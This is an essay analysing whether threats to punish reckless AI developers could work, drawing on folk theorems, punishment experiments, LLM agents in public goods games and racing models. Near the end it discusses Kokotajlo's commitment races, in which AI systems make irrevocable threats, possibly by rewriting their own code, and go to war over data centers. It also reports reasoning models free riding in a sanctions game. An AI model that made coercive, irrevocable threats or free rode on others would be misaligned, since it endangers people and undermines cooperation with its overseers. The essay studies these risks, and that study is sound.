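*Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* uses a different rule, under which a single departure makes everyone choose 100 forever. This is also a Nash equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.70, because Maria would gain 0.69 once by departing and could then do no better than 99.3 afterward. However, it is not subgame perfect. Once the endless punishment has begun, Tom can turn his dial to 30 and get 99.3 instead of 100, and the others have no further punishment for him. One commenter there pointed this out. Others made the same criticism of Taylor's dialogue, but it is mistaken there because the punishment is short, so Tom can still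 lose the return to 99.

Taylor had also changed the rule. At first, each departure added one round of punishment to a running total, and the prisoners chose 100 until they had completed them all. If four prisoners depart at once, four rounds of punishment follow. Someone who then refuses to punish gains 0.70 immediately but adds one extra hot round, four rounds later. At a discount factor of 0.9, that later round is equivalent to a loss of only 0.66 now, so she refuses. Taylor noticed that the extra round could come too late to deter refusal and replaced the running total with a single round of punishment.

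Citing Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem would not have been enough here, because the prisoners always have identical payoffs and one cannot be rewarded without rewarding them all. The same paper gives an example of three players with identical payoffs whose minmax payoff is 0 but who cannot get less than 1/4 in any subgame perfect equilibrium. Neal's example still works because a prisoner who sets a dial to 100 punishes everyone else at once. The prisoners can therefore use the method that Fudenberg and Maskin devised for two players, in which both punish each other for a few rounds, starting over if either stops early, and then return to the plan.

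### Punishing people who do not punish

Tom punishes Maria because the others would punish him if he didn't. Rubinstein (1979) used this idea in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* to construct credible threats for players who do not discount the future. Anyone who breaks off another player's punishment is punished next, for long enough to wipe out what she gained. Anyone who fails to punish her is punished in turn, and so on without limit.

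When players discount future rounds, the chain of threats can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which a player can hold the other to a payoff of 0 only by taking −2 himself. Because the punishment hurts him more than the victim, the others would need a harsher threat to make him carry it out, then a harsher one still against whoever was supposed to punish him. They could make each punishment longer than the last, but rounds in the distant future count for so little that beyond some point extra length adds almost nothing.

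Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* has a simpler example than the dials, an imaginary country with two rules. The first is that everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. The second is that if anyone breaks a rule, speaks out against one or fails to enforce one, all the other citizens must unite to kill that person. If people expect their neighbours to enforce the rules, each does best to take the shocks and help kill dissenters, even if every citizen hates the system. A commenter on Taylor's dialogue gave honour killings as a real case, since parents who kill a child may do so partly because they expect to be punished if they don't.

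Alexander's country is harder to escape than Neal's prison because the penalty falls on the dissenter rather than on everyone. If two people in the prison chose 30 while the rest stayed at 99, the temperature would fall from 99 to 97.62, leaving each of them 1.38 degrees better off. If the others could fine each of the two the equivalent of 2 degrees, and also fine anyone who refused to help punish them, the pair would do better to obey. Another commenter remarked that societies do maintain norms this way, though the norms are usually good.

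The anthropologists Henrich and Boyd (2001) see a problem for any account of cooperation that relies on punishment. Punishing defectors is a public good. If punishers lose something by punishing, cooperators who leave it to others get the benefit without the loss. Punishing those cooperators too only helps if someone is willing to do it. Harmful norms have the same weakness. As long as all the prisoners choose 99, a prisoner who would never turn her dial up to 100 does exactly as well as one who would, so the willingness to punish could fade without anyone noticing.

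### How the prisoners could get out

Two prisoners could lower the temperature by acting together. If Maria and Tom leave their dials at 30 permanently and the other 98 punish them forever, the temperature is 98.6, which is cooler for everyone than the 99 they started with. Neither has a reason to turn their dial back up. If Tom stays at 30, the punishment continues whatever Maria does, so raising her dial would only make the place hotter.

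Game theorists call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group can gain by departing together in a way that its own members would stick to. The equilibrium with everyone at 99 fails this test, since two prisoners are enough to form such a group. A stricter standard, the strong equilibrium, rules out every joint departure that benefits all who take part. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* does not defend 99 by that standard either, since all hundred prisoners could agree on 30. In *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames*, Rubinstein showed that, for players who care only about their long-run average payoff, also requiring threats to be credible does not reduce the set of payoffs that strong equilibria can give.

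A fair objection is that Neal picked an extreme number. With a target of 98 instead of 99, three prisoners would have to hold out together, and with a target of 80 it would take 29. People stuck in bad arrangements often can't organise a group that large, particularly if it is an offence even to suggest it.

They might not need to rebel, though, if they can talk. The economists Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players would carry out a punishment that hurts all of them. After a lapse, someone could propose overlooking it, and everyone would have a reason to agree. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a point where all the players would rather switch to another part of the same plan. Their paper covers two players, but the idea extends easily to larger groups. After Maria's lapse, all hundred prisoners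 would rather go straight back to 99 than spend a round at 100. Since the prisoners always share the same payoff, any punishment hurts them all equally, so the only arrangement that passes the test is the one with no punishments, where they all choose 30.

In the prisoner's dilemma, some punishments survive renegotiation. After a defection, the offender could cooperate for one round while the other player defects. The offender gets nothing and the victim gets $15, so the victim has no reason to let her off. Under Farrell and Maskin's conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way, and in the dollar game a discount factor of one half is enough. A punishment that compensates the victim is therefore easier to make credible than one that only destroys something.

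A single stubborn prisoner might also be enough to lower the temperature. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a later post on the forum, considers a prisoner who keeps her dial at 30 whatever the others do. The punishment then never ends, so the others lose nothing by choosing 30 as well, and the temperature falls to 30. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the rule is subgame perfect, because that finding assumes everyone expects the offender to go back to obeying the rule. Rowan questions this assumption in the dialogue, asking whether people who have just seen a violation shouldn't expect more. Neal concedes that this is a limitation of Nash equilibrium, and that nobody has fully worked out how to combine it with learning from what other players do.

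The post then describes a more stable hell. In one version, the target starts at 89 and rises by one degree for each prisoner who departed from it in the previous round, to a maximum of 100. One stubborn prisoner raises the temperature to 89.4, and the others still have a reason to obey, because a second departure would raise the target again. It would take sixteen stubborn prisoners to bring the temperature below 89. Milder targets are more stable because they leave more room to raise the temperature as punishment.

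None of this explains how the prisoners came to be at 99. One commenter on *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* ran a simulation in which each agent used one of four strategies: always 30, always 100, a random number, or Neal's rule. At each step, an agent had a one in eight chance of choosing again, favoring strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent settled on 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents began with strategies chosen at random, so the experiment shows only that such agents don't drift into the hot equilibrium. Another reader asked how long the agents would take to leave that equilibrium if they all started in it, which is closer to Neal's question. That reader received the code but no result.

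There is also a general reason to doubt that players will reach the equilibria the folk theorem allows. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is computationally intractable in general, given a standard assumption in computer science. That matters less for the dials, where anyone can see that 30 is best. A commenter offered the most plausible story of how people could get stuck at 99, imagining that the place had once been freezing, so high settings helped and people punished anyone who shirked, and that the custom continued after the cold ended.

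### Whether punishment adds only bad equilibria

Rowan wants to punish people for endangering everyone, whereas Neal's prisoners punish people for helping by cooling the room. Several readers thought this difference made the example irrelevant. The folk theorem also supports a comfortable 31 degrees as readily as a lethal 99, so one commenter called folk theorems neutral, because they show that many equilibria exist but not which will occur. The best reply on Neal's behalf is that people who have accepted costly punishment need to be right about whom to punish. If they wrongly believed that a safety engineer had lowered the chance of a good AI outcome by delaying a release, they would be punishing her for helping, as the prisoners do.

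The remaining claim, that punishment adds no good equilibria, is true of the prisoner's dilemma if players are infinitely patient, as Neal assumes, because they can already sustain cooperation by threatening to defect. When players care less about the future, punishment can add good equilibria.

A variant of the dollar game adds a third move, attack. If the other player attacks you, you lose $5 that round whatever you do. If you attack and she doesn't, you get nothing, at least $1 less than you would get by defecting. When both players attack, neither gains by stopping alone, so mutual attack is a second Nash equilibrium of the game played once. A threat to attack forever after any defection is therefore subgame perfect.

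Permanent cooperation is still worth 10/(1 − δ), while a defection followed by endless attacks is worth 15 − 5δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 1/4, so players can sustain cooperation at any discount factor of at least 1/4, compared with 5/14 without attacks. At a discount factor of 0.3, for example, cooperation is worth $14.29. Defecting is worth $15.43 if the other player can only defect in return, but $12.86 if she can attack. Between the two thresholds, players can sustain cooperation only with the threat of attack, because permanent defection was already the worst punishment available in the original game.

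The option to attack also lowers the minmax payoff from $1 to −$5. Players who could never have averaged less than $1 a round in equilibrium can now attack each other forever and lose $5 a round. If an accidental defection sets off permanent retaliation, each player is $15 a round worse off than under cooperation, instead of $9. Harsh punishment therefore reduces the patience that cooperation requires but widens the range of bad outcomes. Which effect matters more depends on how patient the players are and how likely they are to get stuck in retaliation.

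The people Rowan wants to deter probably give little weight to later penalties. The executive in the first section put her chance of paying the fine at 15%, and she would also discount the fine because it would come years later. Neal's claim is weakest for someone like her, because a severe penalty might change her mind where a mild one would do almost nothing.

### A settling of accounts that happens only once

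Rowan's punishment would come after AI had succeeded, when nobody could lower the chance of success any more. Although both characters assume a repeated game, the proposal is more like a single prisoner's dilemma followed by a costly punishment than like tit-for-tat, and it has the same follow-through problem. Rubinstein excluded games with a known last round from his model because the threats in them are "false threats". Rowan therefore can't rely on later rounds to make the punishment credible, and Neal can't use the folk theorem to show that punishing people once would trap anyone in a bad equilibrium.

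The years before success look more like a repeated game. AI companies release new systems every few months and can watch what their rivals do, so a company that caught a rival cutting corners could refuse to share safety research with it until the rival stopped. That would be ordinary retaliation, and it would not have to wait for a good AI outcome.

The years afterward might also be a repeated game. People will presumably go on making dangerous choices, and a state that had punished reckless AI developers might deter someone from taking similar risks with an engineered virus. The state would face one potential offender after another and would have a reputation to protect. It would therefore have a reason to carry out the punishment, which is to prevent later acts of other kinds. If AI developers expect the state to reason this way, they may be deterred as well.

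Fudenberg and Maskin also studied long games with a known end. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy", which here means willing to punish whatever the loss to themselves, then sane players have a reason to act crazy so that others stay unsure. This small chance can have a large effect, but only when many rounds remain. If there is only one occasion to punish, a sane punisher gains nothing by acting crazy, so the threat is only as strong as the chance that the punisher is really vengeful. If that chance is 5%, a $50 million fine deters no better than a certain fine of $2.5 million.

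The folk theorem might apply best to the punishers. People in a good AI future could live for a very long time and deal with each other indefinitely, which would make them unusually patient. They could keep up a norm of punishing old offenders by also punishing anyone who hired, sheltered or forgave one, long after there was nobody left to deter. A judge who thought the sentences pointless might still impose them to avoid being punished, which is also why Tom turns his dial to 100.

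## What experiments on costly punishment found

Neal's claim that punishment is useless rests on reasoning about ideal players. Researchers have also paid real people to play games in which they can spend money to take money from someone else. Most of these experiments use the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for several players, and add a second stage for punishment.

### One round of the game

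Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) used a typical version of the experiment. Four players each get 20 tokens, which are worth real money, and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, even those who put in nothing. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but its contributor only 0.4, so a player always makes more by keeping it. After seeing what the others contributed, each player can assign up to 10 deduction points to any of them. Each point costs the punisher one token and the target three.

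Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth, Paul, contributes nothing. The pot holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player, and Paul still has his original 20. The other three then assign him two points each.

| | Paul | Each of the others | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Paul keeps his 20 | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| The others then punish him | 26 | 22 | 92 |

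The punishment leaves Paul with 6 tokens fewer than if he had contributed, but it also destroys 24 tokens. If it persuades him to contribute from then on, the group gains 12 tokens a round and recovers the loss in two rounds. If this was the last round, the group can't recover the loss.

### Punishing without hope of gain

People pay to punish others even in the last round of a public goods experiment, which a purely selfish player would never do. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily even when it brought the punishers no material benefit, and punished them more the further they fell below the group's standard.

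In a better-known experiment from 2002, the same two economists regrouped 240 students after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Students still punished free riders, even though any improvement in a free rider's behavior would benefit later group members and not the punisher. Cooperation flourished when punishment was allowed but broke down without it, and the threat of punishment alone raised cooperation immediately. Fehr and Gächter concluded that the punishers were acting on negative emotions toward free riders.

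The punishers might still have hoped to prompt others to punish too, which would eventually benefit them. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes an experiment in which players did not learn the results of the punishment stage during the game. Nobody could learn from a punishment or copy it, so players should have punished less if this hope had motivated them, but they punished slightly more.

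The follow-through problem may therefore be less serious for Rowan than it looks in theory, since many people will pay to punish someone even when it is too late to change anything. But the students were paying a few tokens to punish something that had just happened to them. After a good AI outcome, people would be deciding whether to punish acts that were years old and had not led to catastrophe, and their anger might have faded. The cost to each of them could be tiny, though. If a series of trials cost $100 million and 10 million taxpayers shared the bill equally, each would pay $10.

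### Whether anyone ends up richer

Punishment can raise cooperation without making anyone better off. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students from the Boston area play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in some sessions and 3 in others. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. In half of the conditions, players could instead pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

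The last column of the table follows from these payoffs. When cooperation gives the partner 2 units, each cooperative choice creates 1 unit overall. Each punishment destroys 5 units, and each defection only moves money from one player to the other.

| Partner's gain from cooperation | Punishment allowed | Choices to cooperate | Choices to punish | Units created per 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
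| 2 | No | 21.2% | – | 21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | – | 86 |
| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 90 |

The option to punish more than doubled cooperation in the first case, but losses from punishment offset the gain. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average earnings in either case.

The players who punished most tended to earn least, and in the sessions with the smaller benefit, the five highest earners never punished. High earners might have just met nicer partners, so Dreber and colleagues also compared how players responded to a defection. High earners tended to defect in return, as in tit-for-tat, while low earners tended to punish. Punishment seldom restored cooperation, and it sometimes provoked the other player to punish back until both had lost heavily.

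These results support Neal's preference for withholding favors over inflicting harm, at least as advice to an individual. They give less support to his argument that cooperation doesn't need punishment because it is already a possible equilibrium. Punishment can help people reach such an equilibrium. Cooperation was a subgame perfect equilibrium even in the sessions without punishment, yet players who gained little from it chose it only about a fifth of the time.

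Dreber and colleagues noted that in earlier experiments, too, punishment had usually lowered average earnings or left them about the same. They knew of only one exception but said that longer games might produce more. The economists Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton also suspected that earlier experiments had been too short for the gains from punishment to outweigh its costs, according to the University of Nottingham's announcement *The benefits of punishment* (2008).

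Gächter and his colleagues had groups of three play for 50 rounds. Over that many rounds, players who could punish earned a lot more than players who couldn't, according to Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*. Gächter explained that free riders soon learned that others in the group would punish them and began to cooperate, so punishment was rarely needed after that. Cooperation was less secure in the final round, when, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, players tried to get away with free riding or punished others with impunity.

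Two differences probably helped Gächter's players. They had a long future together in which to recover the early losses, and they had few ways to take revenge on a punisher, whereas Dreber's players could retaliate in the next round.

### Punishing people who contributed more

Most early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann and colleagues ran theirs with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities, from Boston to Muscat. The same four people played together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

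| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in eleven cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five, it made no significant difference.

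The cities differed much less in how harshly players punished free riders than in how harshly they punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Herrmann and colleagues call the latter antisocial punishment. It occurred in every city but was rare in Boston. In some other cities, players punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

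Revenge is a likely motive. Players did not know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that the punisher was one of the generous contributors. In the pooled data from all the cities, people who had received more punishment in one round imposed more antisocial punishment in the next. Other players may have disliked do-gooders for making them look bad, or punished anyone who did not behave like the rest.

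Antisocial punishment also seems to reduce contributions more than punishing free riders raises them. Groups that imposed an average of one more point of punishment on free riders contributed about half a token more per person. Groups that imposed an average of one more point of antisocial punishment contributed 2.2 tokens less, or 1.3 less when Herrmann and colleagues compared groups within the same city. These are correlations, and uncooperative groups may be more spiteful for other reasons. But antisocial punishment could plausibly lower contributions, because a free rider who expects to be punished whatever he does has no reason to start contributing.

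Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues see antisocial punishment's harmful effects as one more reason for modern societies to leave punishment to the state. Their players were students from one or two cities per country, so the averages may not represent whole countries.

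### Cooperation or anything else

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had already shown in theory how punishment can support behavior that helps nobody. Their 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modeled a population in which people interact repeatedly in groups and successful strategies spread. Cooperation can survive in this model in two ways.

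In one, a punisher gains enough from her neighbors' better behavior to make up for what she loses by punishing them. A fisherman might gain that much by stopping the others on his lake from overfishing. But Henrich and Boyd explain that such punishers can never become more than moderately common, because others can leave the punishing to them.

The other way depends on what Boyd and Richerson call a moralistic strategy. People who follow it behave as the norm requires and punish anyone who doesn't, including anyone who fails to punish. If nearly everyone follows this strategy, a newcomer does best to follow it too, provided that

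loss from being punished > cost of obeying the norm + cost of punishing others.

In a hypothetical village of ten households, custom requires each to burn $30 worth of firewood every week, and any household can spend $1 to do $5 of damage to another. If one family refuses to burn its wood, the other nine do $45 of damage to it, which is more than the cost of the firewood and the occasional $1 spent punishing a neighbor. A family that declines to punish saves $1 but is then punished itself, suffering about $40 of damage. The village burns $300 a week with no benefit, yet no family gains by stopping alone. In a village of six, a refusal would bring only $25 of damage, and the custom would collapse.

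The condition doesn't depend on whether the norm does any good. It would be just as easy to satisfy if the $30 went toward a flood wall that saved the village. In this respect the model is like the folk theorem. The model also doesn't easily explain how such a norm begins. If one household started punishing the other nine for not burning wood, it would spend $9 a week, and none of them would burn $30 of wood to avoid $5 of damage.

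*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) reports an experiment that tested whether people enforce bad norms, using a version of the public goods game in which contributing hurts both the group and the contributor. Players who could punish each other contributed more than players who couldn't, which left their groups poorer. They may have come to the game believing that decent people contribute. If so, they were enforcing a norm that is usually good but was harmful in this game.

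### Language models that can punish each other

People who discuss Rowan's proposal sometimes imagine AI systems as the punishers or the punished, but AI systems may not behave like the students in these experiments. Researchers have recently had language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play public goods games with sanctions, and the results so far are discouraging for punishment.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose in every round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the sanctioning group receive extra tokens, which they can spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Some ordinary language models kept cooperating at a high level. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to free ride. Because the agents choose their own group, the experiment is weaker evidence about the effects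 of sanctions. The sanctioning group may do better because cooperative agents prefer it.

Two experiments from 2026 assigned LLM agents to games with or without punishment, using nearly the same rules as Herrmann and colleagues. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Punishment did not raise cooperation at any size. Without punishment, human contributions usually decline from round to round, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, so there was less for punishment to correct.

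*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve freely downloadable models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi. For nine of them, the data allowed a comparison between games with and without punishment. Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine, in one case by 53% of the 20-point endowment. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. Two versions of Qwen3 never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

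Part of the explanation may be that there was little room for improvement, since four of the models were already giving at least 97% of their points by the last round without punishment. The agents were also sensitive to irrelevant details. In a separate prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and he regards most of the findings as exploratory. The findings are weak evidence about how a much more capable system would punish people or respond to punishment.

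### How much applies to AI developers

The players in these experiments know exactly what everyone contributed, which nobody could know about AI developers. A company that delays a release for six months may make the world safer or give the lead to a more reckless rival, and people could still be arguing about which it did after a good AI outcome.

Mistakes about who deserves blame weaken a threat, because they punish the people it is supposed to encourage. Paul gains 12 tokens by keeping his money. Suppose that the others take F tokens from him if they think he kept it, and that their judgment is right with probability a. They can see only unreliable evidence of what he did. He will contribute only if the extra punishment he expects from keeping the money is at least as large as his gain:

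F(2a − 1) ≥ 12.

The 18-token fine from the worked round deters Paul only if the others are right at least five times in six. If they are right only 80% of the time, he does better to keep his money, even though the fine would be large enough if they never made a mistake.

They could make up for poor evidence with a harsher penalty. A fine of 60 tokens would be enough even if they were right only 60% of the time. But Paul would have a 40% chance of losing 60 tokens after contributing everything, and would expect to finish with 8. He would stay out of the game if he could keep his original 20 tokens by doing so. A careful engineer who faced a severe penalty and an unreliable court might likewise leave AI for another field, and her replacement might worry less about the penalty and the court.

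Punishment in the laboratory works partly because people learn from being punished. In all but one of Herrmann's cities, people who contributed less than average and were punished raised their contribution in the next round, although the increase was statistically significant in only eleven. Rowan's punishments would come too late for anyone to learn from them in this way. The proposal therefore depends on the threat changing behavior before anyone is punished, as it did in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

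That effect may depend on whom people expect punishers to target. Among the cities Herrmann studied, those with more antisocial punishment in later rounds had lower contributions in the first round, before anyone had been punished. People there may have expected the antisocial punishment, although a general lack of trust could explain both it and the low contributions. An AI company that expected judges to punish it whatever it did would have little reason to be careful.

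Players in the experiments also receive 20 new tokens each round, so a fine never leaves anyone unable to contribute. But a company that lost half its money while advanced AI was being developed might cut its safety research. Punishing only after success avoids this risk, because the dangerous period is over by then.

Waiting also gives the people under threat time to respond. Players in Herrmann's experiment could lose only a modest sum and did not know who had punished them, yet many still took revenge. An executive who expected to go to prison would know who was calling for his trial and would have years to use his company's money and influence against them.

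## Rival camps that each threaten to punish the other

An executive who faced prison for rushing AI could also make the same accusation against the accusers. Rowan assumes that the offenders are people who were reckless with AI. But anyone who thinks AI is arriving too slowly can say that people who delay it are lowering the chance of a good AI outcome, or at least letting people die before it comes.

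### The same charge from both sides

People who want to slow AI down usually reason that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI much more capable than people would serve human interests. A company that builds one anyway puts everyone's life at risk, including billions of people who never agreed to it and own none of its shares. Unlike extinction, a delay can be reversed once the danger has passed. On this view, executives who hurry for profit are risking other people's lives.

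The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the opposite argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He holds that technology is the only perpetual source of economic growth, and that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. If so, holding a technology back mostly hurts people who had no part in making it.

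Andreessen doesn't ask anyone to punish his opponents. 404 Media quotes a passage in which he describes his enemies as bad ideas rather than bad people, though "existential risk" is one of those ideas. But a reader who took his word "murder" literally could apply Rowan's proposal to people who campaign for AI safety.

Andreessen counts only the lives that AI would save, and Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives it might end. Fortune also doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine, but this reply is weaker because limits on the most capable general systems would probably slow medical research too.

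Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and a failed attempt would kill all 8 billion people alive. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a one-year delay, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of failure by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough. Counting the people who would never be born after an extinction strengthens the case for delay. But a delay could also increase the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Nobody can estimate the risk to within a percentage point, so two well-meaning people can each conclude that the other is causing millions of deaths.

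Neither side wants anyone to die, so "murder" is the wrong word for what either does. Developers may create a danger, but campaigners who get AI banned do more than fail to provide a rescue. They are more like someone who holds back a lifeguard, and whether that is right depends on whether the lifeguard was about to endanger other swimmers.

A good AI outcome would not settle who had been right. Developers could say it proved the danger was small, while campaigners could say their pressure had made the systems safe or that everyone had been lucky. Even if the chance of disaster had been 20%, a good outcome would have been four times as likely as a bad one. Whoever had power afterward would probably decide the question in their own camp's favor.

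Both accusations were still current in 2026. People who feared extinction continued to call for a slowdown. On January 1, Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted the episode of its show in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto, so the firm presumably still stands by the general message.

### How threats can make racing worthwhile

Threats between the camps could make a disaster more likely. Imagine two AI companies, Aster and Birch, that each want to build the first very capable AI and distrust each other's plans for it. For Aster, winning is worth 100 and a disaster −100. Losing to Birch is worth 40, because Aster's people would still live in a good AI future, though not the one they wanted. If both companies are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning. If Aster races while Birch is careful, there is a 10% risk of disaster, but Aster wins 70%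 of the time when there isn't one. Aster's choices are then worth

care: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

racing: 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40) − 0.1 × 100 = 63.8.

So Aster is careful. Now each company declares that, if it wins, it will punish the other for having endangered the future. The punishment would make losing worth −60, and Aster's choices become

care: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20

racing: 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60) − 0.1 × 100 = 36.8.

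Racing is now the better choice, although it is as dangerous as before. A careful company loses half the time, while a company that races loses only 27% of the time, because it wins 63% of the time and the other 10% ends in disaster. The threat of punishment therefore lowers the expected payoff of being careful more than that of racing. Racing becomes the better choice once losing is worth less than about 13 points, so a punishment of 27 points would have been enough.

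Birch can reason the same way. Suppose that if both companies race, neither gains an advantage and the risk of disaster rises to 20%. The table shows the value to Aster in each case.

| | Birch is careful | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **No threats, Aster is careful** | 70 | 42.2 |
| **No threats, Aster races** | 63.8 | 36 |
| **Threats, Aster is careful** | 20 | −20.8 |
| **Threats, Aster races** | 36.8 | −4 |

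Without threats, Aster does better to be careful whatever Birch does. The threats make racing the better choice, again whatever Birch does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both companies race and expect −4 each, when they could have had 20 each by being careful.

This reversal depends mainly on the winner punishing the loser for losing. If Birch punished Aster only when Aster had raced, care would still be worth 70 to Aster and the value of racing would drop to 36.8, so the threat would work as Rowan intends. But if Birch's leaders think delay is a form of murder, they may see Aster's caution as the offense.

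The winner also has to escape punishment. An independent court that took 20 points from any company that had raced, whether it won or lost, would lower the value of racing from 63.8 to 45.8 and leave the value of care at 70.

Finally, the threats make Aster race only if disaster isn't too much worse than punishment. If disaster were worth −300, racing under threat would be worth 16.8, and being careful would again be better. Someone who cares about all of humanity would surely consider extinction far worse than her own imprisonment. An executive who thinks mainly of himself might not, since either would ruin his life, and he may race for the same reason that a dictator who fears a trial clings to power. With the other figures unchanged, the threats change Aster's decision only if racing carries a risk of between about 7% and 21%. If the risk is lower, Aster races anyway, and if it is higher,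 Aster is careful even under threat.

### Commitment races

Aster and Birch each hope the other will drop out on hearing the threat against it, so each has a reason to commit to its threat first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this can go wrong among agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, however unfair, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.

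The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

An agent counts as first if it commits itself before it learns of its rival's commitment, even if the rival committed earlier, because an agent that has learned of a commitment will adapt to it. All the agents would benefit if everyone took time to learn about the world and each other, but each gains by committing early, while it still knows too little to commit well.

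Rival camps may also disagree about which behavior their threats are meant to punish. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they have different standards for what counts as bullying. Suppose they are dividing 100 data centers, of which the second AI can use at most 50. One common standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each AI 50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That fraction is two thirds here, so the first AI gets about 67 and the second about 33. If the first demands 67 and the second demands 50, each is asking only for what it considers fair, but each is a bully by the other's standard. Because both have committed to punishing bullies, they go to war.

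Two camps that disagree about what makes a good AI future less likely could each commit to punishing the other. One might bind itself to punish anyone who releases a dangerous system, and the other to punish anyone who obstructs AI. Both would then have to carry out threats they made only to get their way without conflict.

People can usually find a way out of such commitments. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's told her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but she couldn't do it. He thinks AI systems may be more dangerous because they could rewrite their own code to make a threat irrevocable, and might find it easier to convince others that they had. Some might also have little to fear from retaliation. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and he hopes that any AI foolish enough to enter one wouldn't be capable of much harm.

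Even a superintelligent AI might not avoid this trap. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI could resist the pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

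An AI could also promise to lower its demand if the other side made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni (2026) explains in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* why this might not help. Two AIs might each consider demanding 60% of some resource. If one has promised to back down, the other can exploit the promise by demanding more, so both may prefer to make their demands unconditional. And if each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may commit to 60% before they find out.

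### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that could read each other's source code before acting would at least know which threats were real. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. The program carries out any threat it contains, so the player can't back out later.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe CliqueBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets $10 in the dollar game. A player who switched to a different program would get at most $1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players play only once.

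But so are many worse outcomes. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proved a version of the folk theorem for program games, so Neal's prisoners could get stuck at 99 degrees even if they played only once. Each would submit a program that chooses 99 if all hundred programs are identical and 100 if they aren't. A prisoner who submitted anything else would get 99.3 degrees at best.

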